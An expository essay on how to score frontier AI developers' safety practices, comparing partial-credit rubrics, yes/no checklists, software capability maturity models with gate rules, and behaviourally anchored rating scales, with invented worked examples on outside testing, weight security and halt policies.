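OpenAI scored 37% for boosting safety research that July. This probably means that it earned 37% of the credit available for the things Stein-Perlman thought a company should do in that area. A company that did everything on his list to his satisfaction would then score 100%, but it might still not have done enough to be safe, because he didn't claim that the list was exhaustive.

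On this reading, a percentage means little to someone who doesn't know the list behind it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) also scored companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. Its rubric covers eight commitments that companies made in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, while AI Lab Watch gave it 17%. The two results are compatible, because a company can keep most of its promises and still do little of what a critic thinks it should have promised.

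Habryka's defence works well for individual cells but less well for the overall score, where every percentage point counts towards the total. A reader who sees 68% for Anthropic and 0% for xAI in the same row learns there is a difference worth reading about, even if the 68% could just as well have been 60%. Stein-Perlman himself asked readers to trust the words more than the numbers, and described the weights and the scores on particular criteria as "largely judgment calls".

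His claim that no better substitute existed has held up less well, because Stelling and colleagues published reasons with SaferAI's scores, which give critics more to dispute. But someone who wanted to know what companies were doing, and not only what they promised in their frameworks, still needed something like AI Lab Watch.

### A fraction within one criterion

An assessor can make a fraction less mysterious by allowing only a few and describing what earns each one. In 2024, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, in *BetterBench*, did this for AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, using four levels:

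| Points | What earns them |
|---|---|
| 15 | The benchmark fully meets the criterion. |
| 10 | It partially meets the criterion. |
| 5 | Its developers mention the subject without meeting the criterion. |
| 0 | They neither mention the subject nor meet the criterion. |

One criterion, for example, is whether a benchmark's developers report the statistical uncertainty of their results. Under these general descriptions, developers who say their results are uncertain but not by how much would get 5 points, and those who give error bars for some results would get 10. An appendix adds guidance for each of the 46 criteria.

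The scale has only one level between a mere mention and full compliance. Assessors don't have to argue over whether a score should be 37% or 50%, but error bars on one result in twenty could earn the same 10 points as error bars on nineteen in twenty. The scale is also generous to mere mentions, which earn a third of the marks, whereas SaferAI gives 10% for a bare acknowledgement.

Reuel and colleagues tried to apply the scale consistently. Three of them first scored the same benchmark separately and clarified the guidance where they had understood it differently. At least two then reviewed each benchmark independently and agreed on a final score. They had a third reviewer ready to settle disputes but never needed one. They also left out criteria that depended on context or that outsiders couldn't easily assess. These exclusions make the scores easier to check, but they also mean that some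 aspects of a good benchmark don't count.

Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark reasonably good in a category if it averages at least 10 points, because it then at least partially meets the criteria on average. But a benchmark can reach that average while completely failing one criterion. The maintenance category has three criteria: whether anyone has checked within the last year that the code is usable, whether users have a maintained channel for feedback, and whether the developers list a contact person. A benchmark that gets full marks for the channel and the contact person but no points for the code check still averages 10.

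### A sum of yes/no parts

An assessor can also split a criterion into parts that are each either met or not met. PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of scientific papers, does this. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, describes PaperBench's rubric as a tree of checks. Some check whether the system has written code for a part of the paper, such as an algorithm, and others check whether the code runs and produces the required outputs.

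Each check has a weight based on its importance. In the simplest case, the score is the total weight of the checks the system passes divided by the total weight of all the checks. A system that writes the right code but can't get it to run still earns some credit, and no grader has to judge how good the attempt was as a whole.

The same method could have helped with the criterion on outside testing. Suppose a developer gives outside testers four weeks before release with a version of the model that has safety filters, and they need the developer's permission to publish their findings. One assessor awards 50% for this and another awards 30%. If the criterion is only that developers should allow outside testing, neither assessor can show that the other is wrong.

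Suppose two assessors split a criterion into four parts. One weights the parts equally, and the other weights them by how much he thinks they matter.

| Part | Answer | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers had access before release | Yes | 25% | 20% |
| They had at least four weeks | Yes | 25% | 10% |
| They could test a version without safety filters | No | 25% | 40% |
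| They could publish without permission | No | 25% | 30% |
| Score | | 50% | 30% |

The assessors agree on all four answers, which an outsider with the same evidence can confirm, but they give scores of 50% and 30%. The table shows that they disagree about how much a test of a filtered model is worth.

The weights can also change how developers compare. A second developer gives testers an unfiltered model, but only for two weeks, and it controls what they publish. It scores 50% with equal weights, the same as the first developer, but 60% with unequal weights, twice the first developer's score. Someone who thinks testers need time more than they need an unfiltered model could choose weights that put the first developer ahead.

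Even equal weights don't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the parts. If the assessors add a fifth part for naming the testers, and the first developer names them, its score rises from 50% to 60% even though its testing is no better.

People can still argue about the parts and weights, but assessors can settle them before looking at any company and then apply the same choices to all of them. An assessor who awards fractions case by case could be a little kinder to a company he likes, perhaps without noticing. With a fixed list, he could favor that company only by misreporting a fact or changing the rule for every company.

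But the list also limits what he can take into account. Under the four parts, a developer can get full marks even if its testers have no relevant expertise, and it gets nothing for time if it allowed 27 days instead of 28. An assessor awarding a fraction could allow for both. He could add the question "Are the testers competent?", but answering it would require the judgment he split the criterion to avoid.

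PaperBench has an advantage here because the original paper shows what a successful reproduction has to contain. Managing the risks of frontier AI has no comparable reference. Whoever splits a criterion for outside testing into parts has to decide what complete testing would involve, and developers, testers and governments may well disagree.

### Scoring without partial credit

Some tests give no credit for incomplete work. LAB, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, includes a task in which an AI system reviews the contracts for a fictional $458 million takeover and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. According to LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026), the task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. The system completes the task only if it passes all 57 criteria.

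This rule is so strict that a system with a 98% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, would complete the task only about 32% of the time. That may be right for legal work, where the clause a memo misses can be the one that costs the client the most. It might also be right for a safeguard against catastrophe, if a single gap could defeat the safeguard. But the rule would have been useless for comparing AI companies in 2025. No company on AI Lab Watch had full marks in any category, so Anthropic and DeepSeek would both have scored zero.

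## What do capability maturity models add to a scale of levels?

A capability maturity model describes each level, as SaferAI's scale does, but an organisation reaches a level only when it has met the requirements for that level and every lower one. This gate rule prevents a strong score on one criterion from making up for a weak score on another, which can happen in SaferAI's weighted average. The rule is milder than the all-or-nothing rule in Harvey's legal benchmark, because an organisation that falls short of level 3 can still be at level 2.

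### The Capability Maturity Model

In 1986, the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on a method for judging the US government's software contractors. Software projects often ran very late and cost twice as much as planned. Two decades of new programming methods and tools had not fixed this, and many people in industry and government had concluded that the underlying problem was how companies managed the work.

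The levels come from Philip Crosby's 1979 business book *Quality Is Free*, which describes five stages in adopting good quality practices. In *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) recount how Ron Radice and others at IBM, directed by Watts Humphrey, adapted these stages to software. Humphrey took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute in 1986 and added the concept of maturity levels.

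In 1987, the institute published a questionnaire and a short description of the levels. It intended the questionnaire as a simple way to find weak spots, but too many people treated it as the model itself. The institute then wrote out the levels in full as the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which it released in 1991 and revised in 1993.

| Level | Name | How the organisation develops software |
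|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on individuals. In a crisis, they abandon the plan. |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managers track cost, schedule and functionality, and can repeat earlier successes on similar projects. |
| 3 | Defined | The organisation has a documented standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it. |
| 4 | Managed | Staff measure the process and the quality of the product, and keep both within numerical limits. |
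| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to improve the process, prevent defects and try out new ideas. |

Each level above the first has several "key process areas", and each area has goals. Level 2 has six areas, including project planning, quality assurance and subcontractor management. Level 3 has another seven, including training and peer review. To reach a level, an organisation has to achieve every goal in every area.

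Paulk and colleagues were this strict because they thought that practices from a higher level work badly without the ones below. Peer review, for example, belongs to level 3, but managers who have no control over the schedule are likely to drop the reviews as soon as a project runs late. Paulk and colleagues wrote that practices without a foundation "fail at the very point they are needed most". Similarly, measurements from different projects (level 4) mean little if every project works in its own way, and a company can't tell whether a change has helped (level 5) if its results already vary too much.

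The gate rule has little justification if the practices at one level don't depend on those at the levels below. An outside audit of an AI developer's safeguards, for instance, might find serious faults even if the developer has no training programme. Paulk and colleagues accepted that organisations can benefit from adopting higher-level practices early. They noted that assessors often advised companies at level 1 to set up a process improvement group, which is a feature of level 3. A company that did so got no credit for the group in its level.

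The definitions of the highest levels were also partly guesswork. In 1993, the institute had only a few examples of software organisations at levels 4 and 5, so it defined these levels largely by analogy with other industries. Organisations could take several years to move from level 1 to level 2, and usually took about two more for each later level. A frontier AI developer improving at that speed would release many models along the way.

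### One level for the organisation, or one for each process

The CMM gives an organisation a single level, which is convenient for a government choosing between contractors. But each practice belongs to a fixed level. A company with excellent peer review and poor project planning is at level 1, and that number doesn't show what the company does well.

The international standard ISO/IEC 15504 and its successor, ISO/IEC 33020, give each process its own level. A process is a set of activities with a purpose, such as testing software or managing suppliers. An AI developer might be at level 3 for testing its models and at level 0 for reporting incidents. Separate levels show the developer where to improve, but comparing whole companies requires a way to combine the levels.

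In the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2019) define six levels and nine "process attributes", which are the properties that an assessor rates.

| Level | Name | Attributes at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None. The process is absent or fails to achieve its purpose. |
| 1 | Performed | The process achieves its purpose. |
| 2 | Managed | Staff plan and monitor the work, and control its documents. |
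| 3 | Established | The organisation has a standard process, puts it into practice, and checks that staff follow it. |
| 4 | Predictable | Staff analyse the process with numbers, and use the numbers to control it. |
| 5 | Innovating | Staff look for better ways of carrying out the process, and adopt them. |

The level names can mislead anyone who compares models. "Managed" is level 4 in the CMM but level 2 here, so a company that calls its process "managed" tells readers very little unless it also names the model.

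### How an assessor finds the level

Before an assessor could rate how well an AI developer tests new models for dangerous capabilities, the sponsor and the assessor would have to agree on what the assessment covers. In the guidelines from VDA QMC (2026), the quality management centre of the German car industry's association, this step includes choosing the part of the organisation, the processes and the target level for each process. Anyone reading the result needs to know what was covered, because a developer could ask for an assessment of its testing and leave out its security.

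The assessor then gathers evidence. In Automotive SPICE, the car industry's adaptation of ISO/IEC 33020, assessors interview staff and managers about how they actually work, examine what the work has produced, and read the written procedures (VDA QMC, *Automotive SPICE PAM v40*, 2023). For the AI developer, this could mean asking testers how they tested the latest model, looking at the raw results, and comparing both with the official instructions. Assessors use a list of indicators as a guide, but VDA QMC warns against treating it as a mandatory checklist. They have to take account of circumstances such as the size of the organisation.

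Next, the assessor rates each attribute. ISO/IEC set the following bands:

| Rating | Share achieved | Gist of the descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0–15% | There is little or no evidence of achievement. |
| Partially achieved | Over 15%, up to 50% | There is some evidence of an approach and some achievement. Results may be unpredictable in places. |
| Largely achieved | Over 50%, up to 85% | There is evidence of a systematic approach and significant achievement, with some weaknesses. |
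| Fully achieved | Over 85% | There is evidence of a complete and systematic approach, with no significant weaknesses. |

VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026) keeps the same bands. The percentages reflect an assessor's judgment, rather than a measurement, of how much of an attribute the organisation has achieved. The standard breaks each attribute into outcomes. The attribute for managing the work has seven, including clear responsibilities, competent staff and enough resources. An assessor using the most detailed method judges each outcome separately before rating the attribute. Even then, two assessors could agree on every fact and rate the same attribute differently, one at 80% and the other at 90%.

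An assessor who has looked at several projects also has to combine their ratings. Under the standard, the assessor can count "not achieved" as 0, "partially" as 1, "largely" as 2 and "fully" as 3, then take the average and round it to the nearest whole number. Suppose the developer tested three models fully and a fourth not at all. The average is 2.25, so the attribute counts as largely achieved. The standard also allows the median, which is 3, so the attribute would count as fully achieved even though one model was never tested.

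An assessor may use expert judgment instead of a formula, and the report has to name the method. But a strict gate rule can't undo a generous average that comes before it. One badly run project in four may be tolerable for ordinary software, but if a developer tests three models well and a fourth badly, the fourth could be the one with dangerous capabilities.

### The gate rule

The last step is to turn the ratings into a level. In VDA QMC's Automotive SPICE, a process reaches a level when it at least largely achieves the attributes at that level and fully achieves all those at lower levels. For example, to reach level 2, a process must fully achieve its purpose and at least largely achieve both level 2 attributes. For level 3, it must fully achieve those two as well.

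A developer can therefore have some weaknesses at its current level, but it has to fix them before it can go further. Two invented processes show how much this differs from an average:

| | Achieves its purpose | Planning and monitoring | Control of documents | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 86% | 51% | 51% | 63% | 2 |
| Process B | 85% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 1 |

Process B has a far better average, but it is one level lower because 85% counts as "largely" and 86% counts as "fully". That one-point difference at the lowest level outweighs differences of almost 50 points on each of the other two attributes. Few assessors would claim to be able to tell 85% from 86%, so a process near the boundary could get either level.

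The rule makes more sense if the first attribute is something the others can't replace. A developer that often fails to detect dangerous capabilities won't detect more of them by filing its reports correctly. SaferAI's weighted average would let correct filing offset part of that failure.

Strict gates can also make very different organisations look the same. Applying these bands to SaferAI's four dimensions would put every developer, from Anthropic to Cohere, at level 0 in every dimension, because none of the scores reaches 50%. This would misuse SaferAI's scores, which rate documents, but the gate would have the same effect on any group of organisations that are all weak at the lowest level.

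Assessors can avoid some of this loss by publishing the ratings for all the attributes, which ISO/IEC call a process profile. Readers could then see that process B falls short on only one attribute, and how narrowly.

### Levels for security practices

The Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), which the US Department of Energy developed with companies and experts in the energy sector, applies levels to individual practices. The department's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model C2M2 Program* lists more than 350 practices in ten domains and assigns each to one of three levels: initiated, performed and managed. An organisation achieves a level by carrying out the practices at that level. The practices have short descriptions, so an assessor can ask about one activity at a time.

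Practices of this kind could also cover the security of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would have to copy. An invented ladder might look like this:

1. Staff keep a list of everyone who can access the weights.
2. Staff review the list every month and remove people who no longer need access.
3. A written policy makes a named manager responsible for the list, and the company checks that the manager has the necessary staff and training.

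A developer with an excellent policy but no list of who has access would not even reach level 1. An assessor allowed inside the company could quickly confirm most of this. But none of the three steps limits how many people have access, so a company could review a list of 2,000 names every month and still qualify for level 3.

The practices and their levels also change between versions. For version 2.1, released in 2022, the US Department of Energy revised and reordered practices after user feedback. It had also added help text to each practice to help organisations apply it more consistently. A company's level could therefore change even if its security stayed the same.

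Organisations in the energy sector and elsewhere have used C2M2 widely since 2012, according to the US Department of Energy, mostly to evaluate themselves. This suits a company that wants to find its own weak points, because it has little to gain by deceiving itself. But if a frontier developer published its own level, outsiders would have neither the evidence behind it nor an independent assessor's judgement.

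### From cars to frontier AI

The car industry already applies capability levels to AI development. Automotive SPICE 4.0 has four processes for machine learning: analysing the requirements, designing the model's architecture, training the model, and testing it. A fifth covers the data. An assessor can rate each process on the scale from 0 to 5. VDA QMC (2023) reports that the global car industry increasingly uses Automotive SPICE to evaluate and improve processes, although this refers to Automotive SPICE as a whole and not only to its machine learning processes.

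A car company knows roughly what its AI component should do, such as recognising a pedestrian. For frontier AI, someone would first have to write down the processes for managing severe risks and what each should achieve. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible starting points: the generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the framework by Campos and colleagues from which SaferAI took its criteria.

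An assessor could take the levels from ISO/IEC 33020, which its publishers intend for any field, and the processes from a document such as NIST's framework or the European code. Models based on these two would cover different practices even if both used the same six levels, so the same developer could be at level 3 in one and level 1 in the other.

Ziosi and colleagues did not give developers levels. They compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. Their findings nevertheless suggest where these frameworks would help a developer to climb the ladder and where they would not:

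- **Responsibilities.** The frameworks often name a person or group responsible for managing risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. ISO/IEC 33020 requires clear responsibilities from level 2.
- **Resources.** Most frameworks are vague or silent about whether these people will have enough staff and money. Resources also belong to level 2.
- **Improvement.** The frameworks often include plans for updates, but risk management standards require developers to keep improving how suitable, adequate and effective their risk management is. In ISO/IEC 33020, continual improvement of the process begins at level 3.

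These are gaps in documents, and an assessor who could see a developer's budget could still credit the developer for funding its safety team generously.

The higher levels would be harder to define. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, largely because the technology changes quickly. They sort the open problems into three groups: those where experts don't yet agree on the science or the techniques, those where AI developers' practices clash with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but developers don't do it, or do it badly.

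Maturity levels are most useful for the third group. If everyone agrees that developers should report serious incidents promptly, an assessor can find out whether a company has a procedure, trains its staff to use it, and checks that they do. But a company can consistently carry out a poor test for whether a model is hiding its abilities if nobody knows which test would reveal this. Levels 4 and 5 of the CMM presented a similar difficulty, but they could at least draw on the experience of factories that had used statistical quality control for decades.

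### Example: strong documents and no independent audit

Consider an invented AI developer with excellent written procedures for testing dangerous capabilities. It has never had an independent audit, and nobody outside the testing team checks the team's work. An assessor with full access rates the six attributes up to level 3:

| Attribute | What the assessor finds | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
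| 1: Achieves its purpose | The team tests every new model and reports the results before release. | 95% | Fully |
| 2: Planning and monitoring | The team has a schedule, clear duties and enough computing power. | 90% | Fully |
| 2: Control of documents | The records are complete, reviewed and easy to find. | 100% | Fully |
| 3: Standard process | A detailed procedure covers all models. | 95% | Fully |
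| 3: Putting it into practice | Trained staff follow the procedure for each model. | 90% | Fully |
| 3: Checking and improving | The team collects data and updates the procedure, but nobody independent checks its work. | 40% | Partially |

The average is 85%, but the developer is at level 2 because level 3 requires all three of its attributes to be at least largely achieved, and the last one isn't. Better documents can't raise the level, so the developer has to arrange for someone to check the work.

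The result depends on the edition of the standard. ISO/IEC (2015) had only two attributes at level 3, and neither covered assurance. The developer would have fully achieved both, so it would be at level 3. The same is true under Automotive SPICE, which treats quality assurance as a separate process. The missing check would lead to a low level for that process, if the assessment covered it.

Even the 2019 edition may not require an outside audit. One outcome requires the organisation to assure "objectively" that the process follows its own rules, and others require it to act on any departures and improve the standard process. A separate team inside the company might be able to do all of this. If the developer set up such a team and the assessor raised the last score from 40% to 60%, the developer would reach level 3 without an outside audit. Level 3 would guarantee an outside audit only if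 the requirements explicitly included one.

The result also depends on whether the documents match what happens in practice. Suppose the assessor finds that the team tested only half of the developer's new models, and therefore rates the first attribute at 50%. That counts as partially achieved, so the developer drops to level 0, even if its records and written procedures are perfect.

SaferAI could not have learned this from the frameworks alone. A maturity assessment can reveal much more about what a developer does. But if the company keeps the interviews and internal records private, outsiders can check how the assessor applied the gate rule but not whether the ratings were right.

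A level also may not show what kind of problem a developer has. A second developer might have annual audits but no standard procedure, so each team tests models in its own way. If it had fully achieved level 1 and largely achieved level 2, it would also be at level 2. A regulator worried about unchecked tests would prefer the second developer, while one worried about tests that differ from model to model would prefer the first.

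### When a well-managed process has the wrong threshold

ISO/IEC define the capability of a process as its ability to meet current or projected business goals, which the organisation chooses. The CMM similarly predicts that organisations will get better at meeting their goals as they mature. For example, if a company planned to finish ten projects of equal size on 1 May, the average delivery date should move closer to 1 May as the company matures. The CMM also predicts that costs will fall and quality will rise, but evidence is needed to show whether higher levels bring better results in practice.

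In AI safety, a well-managed process may have the wrong target. Suppose a developer tests how much its models improve a novice's chance of completing the steps needed to make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards only if a model makes success at least ten times more likely. The developer runs the test on time, with trained staff and independent checks. It knows how much the results normally vary, and it keeps improving the method. This process could reach level 5. But a model that makes success eight times more likely would still pass without additional safeguards, and good management would make that result more certain.

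Another developer is only at level 1 but has set its threshold at a twofold increase. Its tests are sometimes late, and its records are untidy. If it tests the same model properly, it will add safeguards. Which developer is safer depends on how often the second one's tests go wrong and how dangerous an eightfold increase is. The levels help answer only the first of these questions.

A mature organisation may be more likely to notice a bad threshold. At level 3, the 2019 edition requires staff to check whether the process is still suitable and adequate, and at level 5 they look for better methods. These reviews could lead the developer to reconsider the tenfold threshold. But software companies learn about their mistakes from defects, which are common, while an AI developer hopes never to see the disaster that would prove its threshold wrong. The developer will have much more data on how long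 its tests take and how consistent they are, so it may well make the tests faster and more consistent without changing the threshold.

One remedy is to make a justified threshold part of the purpose of the process. The purpose could be "identify each model that poses an unacceptable risk, using a justified threshold" instead of "test each model against the developer's threshold". The quality of the threshold would then count at level 1, and a developer with a bad threshold could not reach a higher level by managing its tests well.

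The assessor would need evidence of what makes a threshold justified. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2025 that safety frameworks often leave the reasons for their thresholds implicit, and recommended that developers explain their choice and link each threshold to how severe and how likely the harm would be. Someone would still have to judge whether the explanation was convincing. Under the gate rule, if two experts disagreed only about the explanation, one could place the developer at level 0 and the other at level 5.

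## How specific must a level description be?

A descriptor that only requires a threshold to be "justified" doesn't help two experts who disagree about whether a developer has justified its threshold. A more specific descriptor could list what a justification must contain, such as an estimate of the possible harm and the evidence for it. The experts might still disagree, but about a narrower question.

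### Three kinds of wording

General wording works for every criterion. "Partially addressed", for example, can describe a policy on audits or one on cybersecurity. SaferAI therefore needs only seven level descriptors for its 65 criteria, rather than the 455 it would need if it wrote separate ones for each, although it also adds a checklist for each criterion.

The drawback of general words is that people understand them differently. *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (Finley, 1975) describes an experiment in which people ranked fourteen adjectives for job performance from best to worst. They placed "satisfactory" anywhere from fifth to eleventh. People also disagree about whether "superior" is better than "excellent". One assessor may likewise rate as "moderately addressed" what another rates as "partially addressed".

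Descriptors can instead be specific to one criterion. Finley quotes a scale for diligence on which a poor performer "has a touch of laziness" and does only what the job requires, while a good one works much harder. With this scale, an assessor doesn't have to interpret "partially diligent", but still has to judge how much laziness counts as "a touch".

A third kind of descriptor includes sample evidence. For a criterion on pausing, each level could come with a sentence from a real framework that earned that level, and the assessor would compare new sentences with those examples. Such examples may also help when a language model does the scoring. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a model's scores differed from human scores by one to two points on average on a five-point scale. The researchers thought this was probably because the model had no examples or detailed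 rubric.

### The A to F rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses general wording. When it was published, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, and another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025. The rubric was meant to help governments, researchers and civil society judge these frameworks, and to encourage companies to compete on safety.

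It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, which tell graders what to look at:

| Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the developer followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Would it still work if circumstances changed or one part failed? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
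| Feasibility | Can the developer realistically keep its commitments? | Difficulty of the commitments, the developer's competence, resources committed |
| Compliance | Will staff follow the framework? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Can the people who implement it do their job properly? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the framework and the reasons for it? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationale |
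| External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework and whether the developer follows it? | Expert review, audits |

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), with E included. The grade descriptions combine how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room there is for improvement, and whether the developer's effort is in proportion to the stakes.

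These criteria address adequacy more directly than most schemes do. The developer that accepts a one in ten chance per year of causing a million deaths could get 80% from SaferAI for setting a risk tolerance. A grader using the rubric would have to decide whether the developer's framework would keep risks acceptable, and would presumably give it an F for credibility. The developer might still deserve a good grade for transparency, because it stated its tolerance openly.

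Because raters judge effort against the stakes, a grade can also fall without any change to the framework. A few days of testing may be enough for a model that can barely write working code, but careless for one that can break into company networks.

Alaga and colleagues doubt that graders using their rubric can reliably tell the tiers apart and score frameworks consistently. The three considerations may point to different grades. For example, a small developer might have worked very hard on a framework that still has a lot of room for improvement. Two graders could both read the rubric correctly and still disagree, one giving the framework a B for the effort and the other a D for the result.

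Stelling and colleagues make a related objection that a criterion such as robustness names an important property but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. They offer SaferAI's 65 criteria as a more concrete alternative, and they expect a framework that scores high on these to also do well on broader rubrics. That may often be true, but the developer with the reckless risk tolerance shows how a framework could score high on the concrete criteria and still do poorly on a broader rubric.

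Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric:

- **A survey.** Experts read a framework and grade it separately. This is the simplest method, but each expert may have a different idea of what a B means.
- **A Delphi study.** Experts grade the framework, see the group's grades and reasons, and then grade it again. Over several rounds, they can develop a shared understanding of the tiers. However, someone who wasn't in the group can't look that understanding up unless the experts write it down.
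- **An audit.** Auditors examine the company as well as the document. This suits compliance and empowerment best, because a framework alone can't show whether staff follow it or whether the safety team has enough money.

Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as a proposal published without any grades, and nobody seems to have published grades based on it since. The Future of Life Institute also gives safety frameworks letter grades, but it uses different indicators, and its reviewers choose their own weights for them. It is therefore still unknown whether graders using the rubric would agree with each other.

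### Building a scale from examples

Psychologists who study job performance have a method for finding descriptions that people understand in the same way. It produces a behaviourally anchored rating scale, on which examples of conduct mark the levels. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed the method in 1963, and *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) applied it to engineers.

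People who know a job write examples of good and bad conduct. Other people who know the job then sort the examples back into the dimensions of performance they are supposed to illustrate, a step called retranslation. Only the examples they sort consistently go into the scale.

Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994), in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, built such scales for the US Army:

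1. Ninety-three supervisors wrote down incidents that showed good or poor supervision. They described what the supervisor did, the background and the consequences, and produced 841 incidents.
2. Three psychologists sorted the incidents separately, compared their results and revised the categories. They ended up with 12, such as resolving conflicts between employees.
3. The team removed incidents that were illegible, incomplete, too complicated or nearly identical to others, which left 600.
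4. Another 66 supervisors sorted these incidents into the 12 categories and rated how effective the conduct was from 1 to 9. At least 16 people judged each incident.
5. The team kept the 421 incidents that at least half of the judges had put in the same category.
6. It then dropped incidents whose effectiveness ratings varied too much, with a standard deviation above 1.333 points. This left 325.
7. The team sorted the remaining incidents into high, medium and low performance by their average rating, and revised the descriptions of each level to match them.

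Fewer than 3% of the 325 incidents fell in the middle group, so the team mostly had to write the middle descriptions itself, placing them between the high and low ones. Having so few middle examples would be a serious problem for AI ratings, because the hardest decisions are often about partial efforts, such as whether SaferAI should give a policy 25% or 50%.

The judges' agreement on the final examples is also weak evidence of how well they would agree on new cases, because the team discarded 275 of the 600 incidents after people disagreed about them. Someone rating an AI developer can't leave out the clauses of its safety framework that are hard to classify.

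The method takes a lot of work. The supervisors attended four-hour workshops, so together they would have spent more than 600 hours on scales for one kind of job. The method also needs many examples. The Army has thousands of civilian supervisors, but SaferAI found only twelve developers with frameworks to score. Experts would have to invent many of the examples for an AI scale, particularly for things no developer has done yet.

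Examples can mislead raters too. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched recorded lectures and rated the lecturers. The scales contained examples of good or bad conduct that had occurred in the lectures but were not typical of them. The ratings moved towards these examples, whether people read the scales before or after watching. An assessor might similarly overrate a developer because one sentence in its framework closely matches the example for a high level, even though the rest of the framework is vague.

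### One policy in two wordings

Suppose the criterion is whether a developer has a policy to halt development when required safeguards are missing. A five-level scale in general wording might look like this:

| Level | Descriptor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The framework does not address the criterion. |
| 1 | It barely addresses the criterion. |
| 2 | It partially addresses the criterion. |
| 3 | It largely addresses the criterion, with minor gaps. |
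| 4 | It fully addresses the criterion. |

The same five descriptors would work for audits or cybersecurity, but an assessor can't tell from them whether a firm commitment that lists no safeguards counts as partial or as having a minor gap.

A specific version could name the evidence:

| Level | Descriptor | Evidence the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The framework does not deal with halting. | A search of the framework finds no relevant passage. |
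| 1 | The developer treats halting as an option. | A sentence says that the developer "may" halt or "will consider" it. |
| 2 | The developer commits to halting if safeguards are missing. | A sentence says that it "will" halt, and states from which capability threshold this applies. |
| 3 | The developer has also settled the details in advance. | The framework lists the safeguards required at each threshold, applies the halt to training, internal use and release, names who decides, and sets conditions for resuming. |
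| 4 | Someone independent has also checked that the policy works. | A dated report confirms that the listed safeguards were in place for the latest model, and records show that staff have rehearsed a halt or carried one out. |

This scale separates some of the developers that Stelling and colleagues scored at 50% in their discussion of pausing. OpenAI would earn level 2 because it firmly promises to halt at its most dangerous capability level but has not yet specified the safeguards. xAI would earn level 1 because it says only that it "may" shut a system down.

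Meta would also reach level 2, even though its promise covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The descriptor requires only a stated threshold, so it doesn't account for how narrow the promise is. The scale's maintainers could add a rule about narrow thresholds, but they would first have to notice the problem.

They could also attach the developers' own sentences to the levels as examples. An assessor who later read that a developer "may suspend training" could compare it with xAI's sentence and give level 1. "We intend to halt" would be harder to rate, because it is firmer than "may" but weaker than "will". After choosing a level, the assessors could add the sentence and their reasons to the collection for later assessors to use.

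Outsiders can easily check levels 0 to 3, but to check level 4 they would need to see the report and the records, or trust someone who had. Even level 3 doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a developer could meet it by listing a single required safeguard, such as terms of service that forbid users from building weapons. Under the general scale, an assessor could still call that a major gap.

### The costs of specific wording

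Specific descriptors can set the highest level at today's best practice. The Army's supervisors wrote about incidents they knew. Experts who base their examples on current safety frameworks would be similarly limited to what already exists, so the best of those frameworks would define level 4 even if it was poor.

The halt policy scale avoids part of this problem by requiring an independent check, but it could still become outdated. Level 3 applies the halt to training, internal use and release. A developer could comply and still make an existing model more dangerous by giving it better tools. Stelling and colleagues note that such improvements can call for new safeguards even if the model itself hasn't changed.

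Raters could revise the descriptors, perhaps once a year, but this would make scores harder to compare over time, as happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. SaferAI keeps its method fixed for this reason. Raters could reduce the problem by scoring each framework under both the old and new descriptors in the year of the change. A developer that fell from level 4 to level 3 could then see whether its policy had become weaker or the standard had risen.

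The organisation could also let a developer earn a level with different evidence that serves the same purpose. For example, a developer might show that it can halt a training run automatically when a safeguard fails, which could be better than a rehearsal. But the assessor would have to decide whether the alternative was as good, and that decision would be harder for critics to check.

Descriptors need some flexibility because those written for one organisation may not fit another. For instance, a promise to withdraw a model means much less from a company that lets anyone download it. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* concludes that a scale used in a new setting may work less well because some examples don't suit that setting and the raters didn't help to write them.

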